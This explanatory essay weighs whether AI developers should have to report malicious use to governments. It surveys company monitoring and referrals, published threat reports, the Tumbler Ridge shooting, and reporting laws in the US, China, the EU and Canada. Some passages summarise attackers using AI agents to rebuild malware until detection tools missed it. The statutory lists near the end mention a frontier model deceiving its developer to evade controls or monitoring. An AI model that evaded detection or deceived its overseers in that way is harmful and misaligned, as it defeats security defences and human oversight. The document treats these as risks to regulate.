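# Should AI developers be legally required to report detected malicious use to governments?

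## How AI companies detect malicious use and decide whom to tell

Companies that offer AI models to the public monitor how people use them, and some of the use they find is malicious, such as hacking, fraud, covert propaganda and plans for violence. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, the law requires companies to report only a few categories of material. Otherwise, a company can close the account and decide whom to tell, if anyone. That arrangement came under pressure in 2026, after a mass shooting in Canada by a person whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had closed eight months earlier without calling the police.

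Whether the law should take the decision away from companies depends on what "reporting" means, and people in this debate use the word for three practices. In a threat report, a company publicly describes malicious use that it found and stopped, usually without naming users. In a referral, a company discloses a particular user's identity or conversations to police on its own initiative. An incident report notifies a regulator or other public body that a defined harmful or dangerous event involving an AI system has occurred. A referral can lead police to visit someone's home, while a threat report seldom affects any individual and an incident report can omit users' names. A person can therefore consistently support a legal duty for one of these practices and oppose it for another.

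### From an automated flag to a call to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) describes the company's procedure for violent users of ChatGPT. Classifiers (models that sort text into categories such as "threat" or "harmless"), reasoning models, blocklists and other tools first scan what users write and how they behave, and flag apparent violations. Trained staff then read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's pattern of behavior over time. OpenAI uses human review because software can detect a sign of concern but miss the intent behind it. For example, the same sentence could come from a thriller writer or a would-be attacker.

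The reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. Most cases go no further than OpenAI and the user. The few that show signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts advise on the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others."

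Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a somewhat different sequence for organized operations on its *Threat Intelligence* page. The team gets leads from detection tools, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators work out what the actor was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the actor is. They ban the accounts, improve the safeguards, and share what they learned with governments, partners and the public "when relevant."

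Federal law in the United States lets providers disclose users' communications to police in an emergency but does not require them to. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars the services it covers from giving the contents of users' communications to the government. A provider may do so without a warrant, however, if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Federal law imposes no general duty to disclose. The best-known exception is child sexual abuse material, which providers must report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

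Under OpenAI's (2026) policy on government data requests, which took effect on January 1, US police who want the content of conversations need a warrant or its equivalent and must identify the account and the period. OpenAI tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids notice or notice would be dangerous or counterproductive. It may disclose data without legal process when someone's life is in danger. These protections apply to requests that the government initiates. When a company refers a user to police on its own initiative, it chooses which conversation to share, and police receive text they would otherwise have needed a warrant to get.

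It is hard to know how often this happens. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content, 28 emergency requests and 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. It gives no figure for referrals OpenAI made to the police on its own initiative, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the company makes ten a year or a thousand.

### What the companies publish

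Threat reports are the most visible part of the voluntary system. OpenAI began its series in February 2024 and had disrupted and reported over 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). In 2026, OpenAI published reports every two to four months. In February, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covered romance scams and covert influence operations. NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) relayed that one dating scam against Indonesian men likely defrauded hundreds of victims a month. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* covered two clusters of accounts that likely originated in China. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) followed in August, and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* on October 8.

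OpenAI's October report describes a Russian operation that ran a fake research center in Latin America and an Iranian one that pitched articles to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) notes that OpenAI traced nearly 100 published or republished articles to the Iranian operation but did not identify the outlets. Their readers therefore cannot find out from OpenAI which articles to distrust. OpenAI also rates the reach of such campaigns on a published scale, which makes them easier to compare. It placed the August operation at the lower end of Category Three and the Russian one in October at Category Five. But a "network" or "cluster" can be a handful of accounts or a great many, so a count of 40 networks does not measure how much misuse there is.

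Anthropic publishes less often and at greater length. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. The previous general report appeared in August 2025, and the company published a report on a single espionage campaign in between. One case in the 2026 report describes a suspected Russian espionage operator who targeted more than 20 organizations. The operator's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they "aren't typical misuse." This selection makes the report useful to defenders but almost no help in estimating how common misuse is.

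Google's security researchers publish their findings the most regularly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) came out on November 16, after editions in February, May and September. Its evidence is also broader. The group said the May edition drew on Gemini, Google's own model, on the group's research and on the work of Mandiant, a Google unit that investigates break-ins at client organizations. That month Google announced that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw still unknown to the software's maker) that it believed AI had helped to develop. Google said its discovery may have prevented a wide-scale attack. The company says it counters abuse of Gemini by using classifiers, building protections into the model and disabling accounts.

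Microsoft sees much of this activity from the victims' side, through the security of its own products. In July 2026 its threat intelligence team described CaptiveCrunch, a method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel WiFi. Two months later Anthropic identified the same method in the work of the suspected Russian operator. Microsoft had published on the technique and Anthropic could see the AI workflows behind the campaign, so a defender needed both accounts to understand the whole operation.

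The companies say little about whom they told. Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate." Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI informed "the relevant authorities" of both October cases. The August report records the bans but mentions no notice to any government. In an earlier case, involving the Russia-linked "Rybar" network, OpenAI passed technical indicators to other companies and "relevant stakeholders," UNITED24 Media reported. Readers can't tell from these phrases which agency, in which country, received what and when, so a government that wanted to know whether it had missed something would have to ask.

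### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known threat report came in November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to break into computer systems. The group targeted about 30 companies worldwide and succeeded in a few cases, according to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long chains of steps, did 80% to 90% of the work. Humans stepped in at four to six decision points in each attempt.

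Anthropic said it first detected the operation in mid-September 2025. Over about ten days, its investigators mapped the operation and closed accounts as they found them. It also notified affected organizations and coordinated with authorities it did not name. It published its account on November 13, about two months after the first detection.

Disclosure was perhaps quick for the victims and the authorities, who heard before the public did. Everyone else had to wait, and by September 2026 Anthropic found that the method had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated," from state services to lone individuals. Earlier publication might have given defenders a head start, but it might equally have taught other attackers the technique, and it is unclear from this case which effect is larger. A confidential notice to a government agency avoids that dilemma. Anthropic gave one voluntarily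 in this case, and chose the recipients and the timing itself.

### Sharing between companies

A user banned by one company can open an account with a competitor the same day, which is the main argument for companies to warn each other. The formal channel for this is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 it announced an information-sharing agreement among its member firms. According to a November 2025 summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, members share three kinds of information: flaws that could compromise the safety or security of AI, threats involving unauthorized access to frontier models or manipulation of them, and capabilities with potential for large-scale harm to society. The agreement is deliberately narrow and focuses on risks to national security and public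 safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

A romance scam or one person's plan to attack a school fits poorly into any of these categories. The Future of Life Institute found the details of how members use the agreement unclear. It also found no public evidence that xAI, which makes the Grok models, systematically shared such information with anyone in the industry. The agreement may work well for the gravest technical threats, but outsiders cannot check. Even if it does, it is not a substitute for notifying the government, because the information goes to other companies.

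### The case for keeping it voluntary

Companies defend their discretion first on grounds of privacy and trust. In *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon*, sent to Canada's AI minister, the company's vice president of global policy described referrals as "complex, challenging decisions" and stressed that the vast majority of users act responsibly and need a private, secure product (O'Leary, 2026). This concern has some merit, because people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else and may stop if they expect the police to read along. But OpenAI already scans conversations, has staff read the flagged ones and refers some to the police, which means much of the harm to trust exists without any law. A legal duty could add over-reporting, if companies that fear penalties send police every doubtful case.

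The second argument for leaving reporting to companies is flexibility. OpenAI rewrote its referral criteria in a few months with the help of mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts, and a legislature could hardly have moved that fast. But the same freedom let OpenAI set its earlier threshold where it liked, with no outside body in a position to object. A law can also set a minimum and leave companies free to report more.

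A voluntary system should also be fast, since a company can contact the authorities without first filling in a form or getting a legal opinion, but the record is mixed. OpenAI promised direct points of contact with Canadian police only in February 2026, after the shooting and at the request of ministers. Preparation seems to matter more for speed than the absence of a legal duty does, and a law could require that preparation.

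Publishing how a company caught one attacker may help the next avoid detection, since persistent attackers "continuously test our safeguards," as Anthropic put it. This is a serious objection to requiring companies to publish threat reports with prescribed contents. It is a much weaker objection to requiring referrals or confidential incident reports, because attackers don't see them.

Companies risk being sued whether they report a user or stay silent. An innocent user who is reported may sue, and the family of a girl whom the Canadian attacker seriously injured has sued OpenAI for negligence. A company that records its suspicions also creates evidence that it knew of a danger. A reporting law could shield companies that report in good faith from liability, which they cannot do through voluntary policies.

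### Tumbler Ridge

The shooting was the voluntary system's hardest public test. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026). About 25 people were injured (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

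In June 2025, OpenAI's software detected the attacker's account, and reviewers examined it for policy violations and for a possible referral to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not call the police because, in O'Leary's words, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. After police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had evaded the ban by using a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching repeat violators had missed. It then reported that account to the police.

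OpenAI had changed its criteria by the time of the February 26 letter. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a risk of imminent violence, and under the new protocol it would have referred the account it banned in June to the police. O'Leary dated the work with experts on these criteria to "several months ago," which suggests that at least part of the change came before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. If there was none, the June account went unreported even after the new rules called for referring it.

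OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April, writing that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted law enforcement. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient." He had earlier argued that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting. That is possible but unproven, since it depends on what the police would have done with a referral eight months before the attack.

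In this case, OpenAI applied its existing rule for referrals, but the rule was too strict. A law requiring companies to report "credible and imminent" threats would not have changed the June decision. Although the case is often taken as proof that referrals should be compulsory, it supports the narrower conclusion that a reporting law's effect depends heavily on its trigger, the event or knowledge that creates the duty to report. A looser trigger would have caught this account, along with an unknown number of accounts whose owners never hurt anyone.

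### Referrals since the shooting

*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two referrals Anthropic made in 2026, drawing on press accounts of the police records. In one, a user told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and notified the San Francisco police the following Tuesday at 9 a.m. "This is our safeguards process working as intended," a spokesperson told the *San Francisco Standard*. The man said he had been joking, and as of September 4 police had neither arrested nor charged him.

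Six weeks later, early on a Saturday morning, a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Software flagged the messages, a human team reviewed them, and Anthropic informed the police, who arrested her at home. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that she is charged with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony in Florida. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

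Anthropic is hard to fault for calling in either case. The delay in the first is harder to understand, because a threat that warranted a call to the police on Tuesday presumably warranted one on Friday. Brinsa objects mainly to the lack of a published standard, because Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do but not who decides, how fast or at what threshold. In San Francisco, the company was also judging a threat against its own staff, and outsiders cannot check whether it would act as readily for a stranger.

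Some American prosecutors think AI companies alert police too rarely. On December 3, 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence sent letters signed by 21 prosecuting attorneys to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and several other companies, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). The prosecutors accused many platforms of failing to cut off dangerous conversations or "alert law enforcement to significant risks." They want five safeguards, including human review of high-risk conversations about firearms and referral of serious threats to police or mental health crisis teams. Crisis teams matter here because the letters cite suicides as well as attacks on others. OpenAI notifies police only about risks to other people, and directs users who may harm themselves to helplines, trusted contacts and emergency services.

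The prosecutors asked the companies for meetings and also complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy to alert police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. The practice described in OpenAI's April statement ("we notify law enforcement") is voluntary. OpenAI decides when a risk is imminent and credible, and it can change both the wording and the practice without anyone's approval.

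## Laws that require reports about what users do

The law already requires companies to report some of what users do. In the United States, they must report child sexual abuse material (CSAM); in China, almost any unlawful use; and in the European Union, suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government introduced four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, would regulate chatbots but leave reports to the police voluntary.

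| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Must the company search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 18 U.S.C. 2258A | Actual knowledge of apparent CSAM, child sex trafficking or online enticement of a child | NCMEC | "As soon as reasonably possible" | $850,000 for a first knowing and willful failure, $1 million for a later one | No |
| China: Article 14 of the 2023 interim measures | Discovery of illegal content or illegal use | "Relevant competent departments" | No fixed period | Up to 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law; suspension of the service | Yes, under a separate rule |
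| EU: Article 18 of the Digital Services Act | Information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening life or safety | Police or judicial authorities of the country concerned | "Promptly" | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | No |
| Canada: Bill C-34 (not yet law) | None that is binding; guidelines would cover a suspected risk of death or serious bodily harm | Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) | Left to the guidelines | None for failing to notify police | No |

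Outside China, these rules concern children and physical danger. They probably would not have required Anthropic to report the Chinese espionage campaign it disclosed in 2025, and they probably would not cover a romance scam either.

### Child sexual abuse material in the United States

Section 2258A obliges online services to report to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit. NCMEC works out where the offense probably took place and passes the report to police there. The duty originally centered on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and the REPORT Act of 2024 added child sex trafficking and online enticement. The duty applies only when the company actually knows of an apparent offense. If a CSAM offense seems planned or imminent, the company may report it but doesn't have to.

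The statute explicitly does not require companies to monitor users or search for illegal material. Congress had a constitutional reason not to require searches, since courts may treat a search that the government compels as the government's own. As a result, companies differ greatly in how much they find. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, just over 300 of the more than 2,000 companies registered to report sent any reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than 75% of company reports. Only 78 companies used NCMEC's list of digital fingerprints for detecting known images. Some of the companies that sent no reports may have had nothing to find, but a company that doesn't look will seldom gain the knowledge that triggers the duty to report.

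OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports covering 126,226 pieces of content in the first half of 2026. It counted 75,027 reports and 74,559 pieces of content for the same months of 2025, so the number of reports rose by 69% in a year.

That increase does not necessarily mean that more people committed crimes. OpenAI may send several reports about one user or one image, for instance when the same picture appears in two accounts. If it later sends more information about a serious case, that counts as another report. The total can also rise because the company has more users or better detection.

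Changing the law can increase reporting even more. Online platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023, the year before Congress made such reports compulsory, and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Trafficking almost certainly did not grow twelvefold in two years, and NCMEC attributes the rise to the new duty. This suggests that requiring reports brings in some that companies would not otherwise send.

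Police cannot act on many of these reports. NCMEC received more than 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some connection to generative AI, and 1.1 million of them came from Amazon AI Services, which had detected possible CSAM in data for training models. None of Amazon's reports gave a location or a suspect, and NCMEC told Senator Charles Grassley that "zero" were actionable (The Washington Times, 2026). Amazon said it did not have the necessary details "because of how this data is sourced." The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026) notes that the law did not require Amazon to provide them.

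The remaining reports were generally more useful. More than 182,000 involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated CSAM. Another 133,000 contained too little information for NCMEC to tell how AI was involved, though police might still have been able to identify a suspect from some of them.

A senior NCMEC official, Fallon McNulty, called Amazon "an outlier" and said other companies' AI-related reports had included actionable data, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. But in NCMEC's own figures for the year, more than half of the reports from Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI also lacked enough information to show where the offense took place. TechNadu's *8 Tech Giants' CSAM Reporting Deficiencies Investigated Following NCMEC Documented Findings* states that 0% of the 2,838 reports from Invoke AI, which offers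 image-generation software, had usable location data. OpenAI is not on NCMEC's list of poor reporters, which shows only that at least half of its reports had enough location information. Across the technology industry, more than 10% of reports lacked it.

NCMEC saw significant progress in reporting by Amazon AI Services and X.AI in the first months of 2026. Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies in April, and NCMEC later told him that all eight had improved their reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon said it had substantially reduced its false positive rate, so some of its 2025 reports presumably concerned lawful material.

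Section 2258A leaves the contents of a report largely to the company's discretion, and publicity, rather than the statute, seems to have made reports more useful. A law on violent threats would face the same problem. If it required a report but not the facts police need to find the person making the threat, companies could fully comply by sending reports that don't help anyone.

### China's duty to report illegal use

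China has the broadest duty. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report to the authorities. A provider that finds a user engaging in illegal activity must keep the records, report to the authorities, and act against the user, with measures ranging from a warning to ending the service.

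The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there.

Unlike Article 14, an older Chinese rule requires providers to look for illegal use. Under Article 10 of China's provisions on "deep synthesis" (technology that generates text, images, sound or video), in force since January 2023, providers must use software or human staff to review both what users enter and what the system produces. They must also report any illegal or "undesirable" information they find. American and EU law do not combine a duty to search with a duty to report.

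In Chinese law, "illegal" covers both crimes and administrative offenses, which police can punish with a fine or a few days' detention. Article 4 of the interim measures also forbids content that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity and social stability, along with terrorism, violence, obscenity and "false and harmful information." A provider that followed the measures as written would have to report a user who wanted help with a pamphlet against one-party rule as well as one who was planning a robbery.

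Later rules added to this system without replacing Article 14. Under labeling rules that took effect in September 2025, a provider may supply AI-generated material without a visible label if the user asks, but must then keep logs that include the recipient's details for at least six months. These logs make it easier to trace a user afterward. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the top fine for mishandling prohibited information to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

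The regulator proposed a different approach in its December 2025 draft rules for chatbots that imitate a human personality. If a user spoke of suicide or self-harm, a human employee would have to take over the conversation and notify the user's guardian or emergency contact. A call to a relative may help a suicidal person more than a report to an official, and it exposes the conversation to fewer people.

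### Article 18 of the EU Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, in full effect since February 2024, contains a duty much closer to the one that critics of OpenAI want. Article 18 requires a hosting service to inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information that raises suspicion of a crime involving "a threat to the life or safety of a person or persons." The crime may be past, present or likely to happen, and the service must hand over all the relevant information it has. If it cannot tell which member state is concerned, it can inform the authorities of the country where it is established or has its legal representative, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

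This threshold is lower than OpenAI's, because a crime can be likely without being imminent, and a company can suspect one before it has seen credible planning. But Article 8 of the act rules out any general obligation to monitor users, so a company has to report what it discovers but does not have to search for it.

The act does not mention chatbots, so whether Article 18 covers them depends on how the act defines hosting, which is storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. A chatbot's answers don't fit this definition well, because the company's own model produces them. But a threat usually appears in what the user types, and services such as ChatGPT save those messages so that the user can return to them. Users also upload files and share conversations through links. The argument that Article 18 applies is therefore fairly strong for services that save chats, and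 weaker for those that delete each exchange immediately.

OpenAI publishes annual transparency reports under the act, so it evidently accepts that the act covers at least part of its business. But the act has different rules for different services, and Article 18 binds only hosting services. It might not apply to private conversations even if the European Commission classed ChatGPT's search function as a very large search engine. A company that wants to be safe in Europe still has good reason to report serious threats, because the possible fine is large.

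### Canada's Bill C-34

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would create a Digital Safety Commission to supervise social media and large chatbot services. Among chatbots, the bill would cover only those that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, and regulations would set the number of users above which the rules apply. The cabinet could also apply the rules to a smaller service that posed a significant risk.

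Section 51 requires a chatbot to break off immediately and direct the user to a suitable crisis service if the user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The service must be available at that moment and let the user interact with a human being. This may help someone who is wavering, but someone determined to attack others can ignore the suggestion, and nobody else will know. Under Section 12, operators need not proactively search for harmful content, but a chatbot can't respond to a threat it hasn't recognized, so in practice operators would have to screen every conversation automatically.

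The bill addresses police notification mainly through disclosure requirements. Under section 58(1)(f), an operator must describe to the Commission the criteria and processes, "if any," that it uses to decide whether to notify the RCMP or another police force. The provision covers content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. Because of the words "if any," an operator without criteria could comply by saying that it had none. Under section 58(1)(g), the operator must also report the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances of each.

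The operator must publish most of this in a digital safety plan. The public version must leave out the circumstances and anything that could harm an investigation, but it would normally include the number, so Canadians would learn how often OpenAI calls the police. OpenAI's current transparency page does not disclose this. An operator that failed to provide the information could face a penalty of C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

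The bill also tells the Commission to issue guidelines on when an operator "should" notify the RCMP, what to include and how to send it. The Commission would first have to consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner, and would have to explain to the Privacy Commissioner why it rejected any recommendation. The guidelines would use the same trigger as the disclosure rule, which does not require the danger to be imminent. Penalties apply to breaches of the act, its regulations and the Commission's orders, so an operator would not be fined just for ignoring the guidelines. A court hearing a negligence claim might still treat them as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

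As introduced, the bill contains no express duty to report a threat. Section 52 might allow one later, because it requires operators to implement "any measures" that regulations prescribe for users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The Commission could try to use such regulations to require operators to call the police. But section 128 requires a government review, within three years of that section taking effect, to recommend whether to impose exactly this obligation. An operator would therefore have a good argument that the Commission doesn't already have the power, since Parliament would hardly ask for that recommendation if it did.

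In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, criticized the bill more generally for leaving so much open. He counted 50 key decisions that it defers, 19 to the cabinet and 31 to a Commission that does not yet exist. The bill defers the most important decision about threats of violence.

In early December 2026 the bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee. The committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The responsible minister, Marc Miller, said he was open to "reasonable" amendments, according to Karadeglija's *Government open to amending digital safety bill* (2026). The proposals that MediaPolicy.ca describes concern the minimum age for social media, the definition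 of hate, platform design and the inclusion of video games, but not compulsory notice to police. The government has a majority, so it can decide which changes pass.

British Columbia's attorney general asked Canada's federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

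### Lawsuits and the therapist's duty to protect

Courts could create a duty to report without new legislation. Besides the negligence suit over Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI faces one in California alleging that it should have alerted law enforcement to warning signs in a user's conversations, according to NetNewsLedger's *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026). These claims differ from "failure to warn" claims in product liability, which allege that a manufacturer didn't tell customers about a product's dangers. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, made a failure-to-warn claim against OpenAI in 2025.

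American law does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. A patient at a university clinic told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who detained the man briefly and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

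In *Tarasoff*, the court held that the relationship between therapist and patient creates a duty to third parties. When a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning the victim, notifying the police or taking some other step. The case is an awkward precedent for a duty to call the police, because the psychologist had called them and the court still allowed the lawsuit to proceed.

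California has since narrowed the rule. In 1980 its Supreme Court found no duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighborhood. A state statute now limits a therapist's liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and protects therapists who make reasonable efforts to inform both the victim and the police.

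*Tarasoff* is difficult to apply to an AI company. A therapist has professional training and usually knows the patient, while OpenAI has an enormous number of users and may know little more about each than an email address. But the comparison is more plausible once an employee has read a conversation and closed the account because of it, because the company then has specific knowledge of one person and a call takes little effort. Plaintiffs would still have to show that the victims were identifiable enough and that a call would probably have prevented the harm. *Tarasoff* also does not bind Canadian courts, which would apply their own law of negligence.

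OpenAI may also invoke Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability as publishers of what others write. But in *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not block a woman's claim against a modeling website that allegedly knew two men were using it to find victims and did not warn its users. The court did not decide whether the website had a duty to warn.

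If courts did extend *Tarasoff*, they would have to decide whether the duty covers only what a company knew or also what it should have known. A duty based on actual knowledge would resemble the CSAM law, but it could tempt companies to look less closely. Covering what they should have known would remove that temptation but push them to monitor everyone. Limiting the duty to actual knowledge seems more defensible for a service with so many users, provided that companies cannot escape it by refusing to read their own alerts.

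### American bills on chatbots and violence

State legislatures have considered many chatbot bills, but mostly to address other dangers. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) covered 98 bills in 34 states and three federal proposals as of March 18. It listed 18 state bills in detail, nearly all of which had passed at least one chamber. None of the 18 is marked with the tracker's code for emergency reports to law enforcement. A bill at an earlier stage, or one introduced since March, could still require such reports.

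California's SB 243, which the governor signed in 2025, reflects legislators' preference for aggregate reports over reports about individual users. Operators of companion chatbots must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. From July 2027 they must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many such referrals they made, without identifying users. The state can use these counts to learn how common such crises are.

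Florida's attorney general, who accuses OpenAI of facilitating a deadly shooting at Florida State University, wants to punish companies instead. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*, he is seeking legislation that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots participate in crimes. Such fines could lead companies to over-report, as a legal duty to report might, even if the law didn't require them to call the police.

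## Laws and proposals that require reports about AI incidents

The main laws that require incident reports are the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. All three cover some consequences of malicious use, but none clearly requires a report when the developer catches the misuse in time, because stopping an attack usually prevents the harm that would have triggered the duty to report.

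### The EU AI Act

The EU's duties depend on the term "serious incident." The amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, defines it as any "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
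- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A failed attack normally leads to none of these. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, also read the definition as leaving out near misses. They point out that the act never defines "incident" by itself. This matters for malicious use, because a model that does exactly what a hacker asks is not malfunctioning. Harmful misuse probably still counts as an incident, since the definition includes indirect consequences, but the text leaves this unclear.

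Article 73 applies this definition to high-risk AI systems, which include systems for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and safety components of some regulated products. Providers have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents. A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so Article 73 would not cover most of the misuse that OpenAI and Anthropic describe in their threat reports.

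The EU also postponed much of the high-risk regime in July 2026. Under the amending regulation from the Council of the European Union (2026) and the European Parliament, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and from August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The amendments did not postpone the chapter containing Article 73, so the article has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but it covers few systems until the classification rules take effect.

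Under the amendments, if the same company developed both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model it is built on, the report now generally goes to the European Commission's AI Office, which must promptly inform the national authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes this as part of a wider shift of enforcement to the AI Office.

Article 55 is more relevant to malicious use. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk," which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must track serious incidents and report relevant information about them to the AI Office "without undue delay." This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaches in August 2026.

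The specific deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 signed by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Signatories promise an initial report within two days if their model's involvement led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten days for a death and within 15 days for the remaining harms. The five-day category explicitly includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A successful break-in could therefore be reportable even if nobody was hurt and no infrastructure failed.

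That promise is weaker than a statutory duty. The Council of the European Union's text describes such codes as having "limited legal effect," and a company that has not signed could argue that a break-in is not a serious incident unless it leads to one of the four harms. Even under the code, a failed break-in would be hard to call a breach.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's law has been in force since January 2026. The legislature's findings, in the copy held by the AI policy database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mention hacking and biological attacks with AI among the dangers. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and both use the same list of "critical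 safety incidents":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

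A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with "no meaningful human oversight"; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

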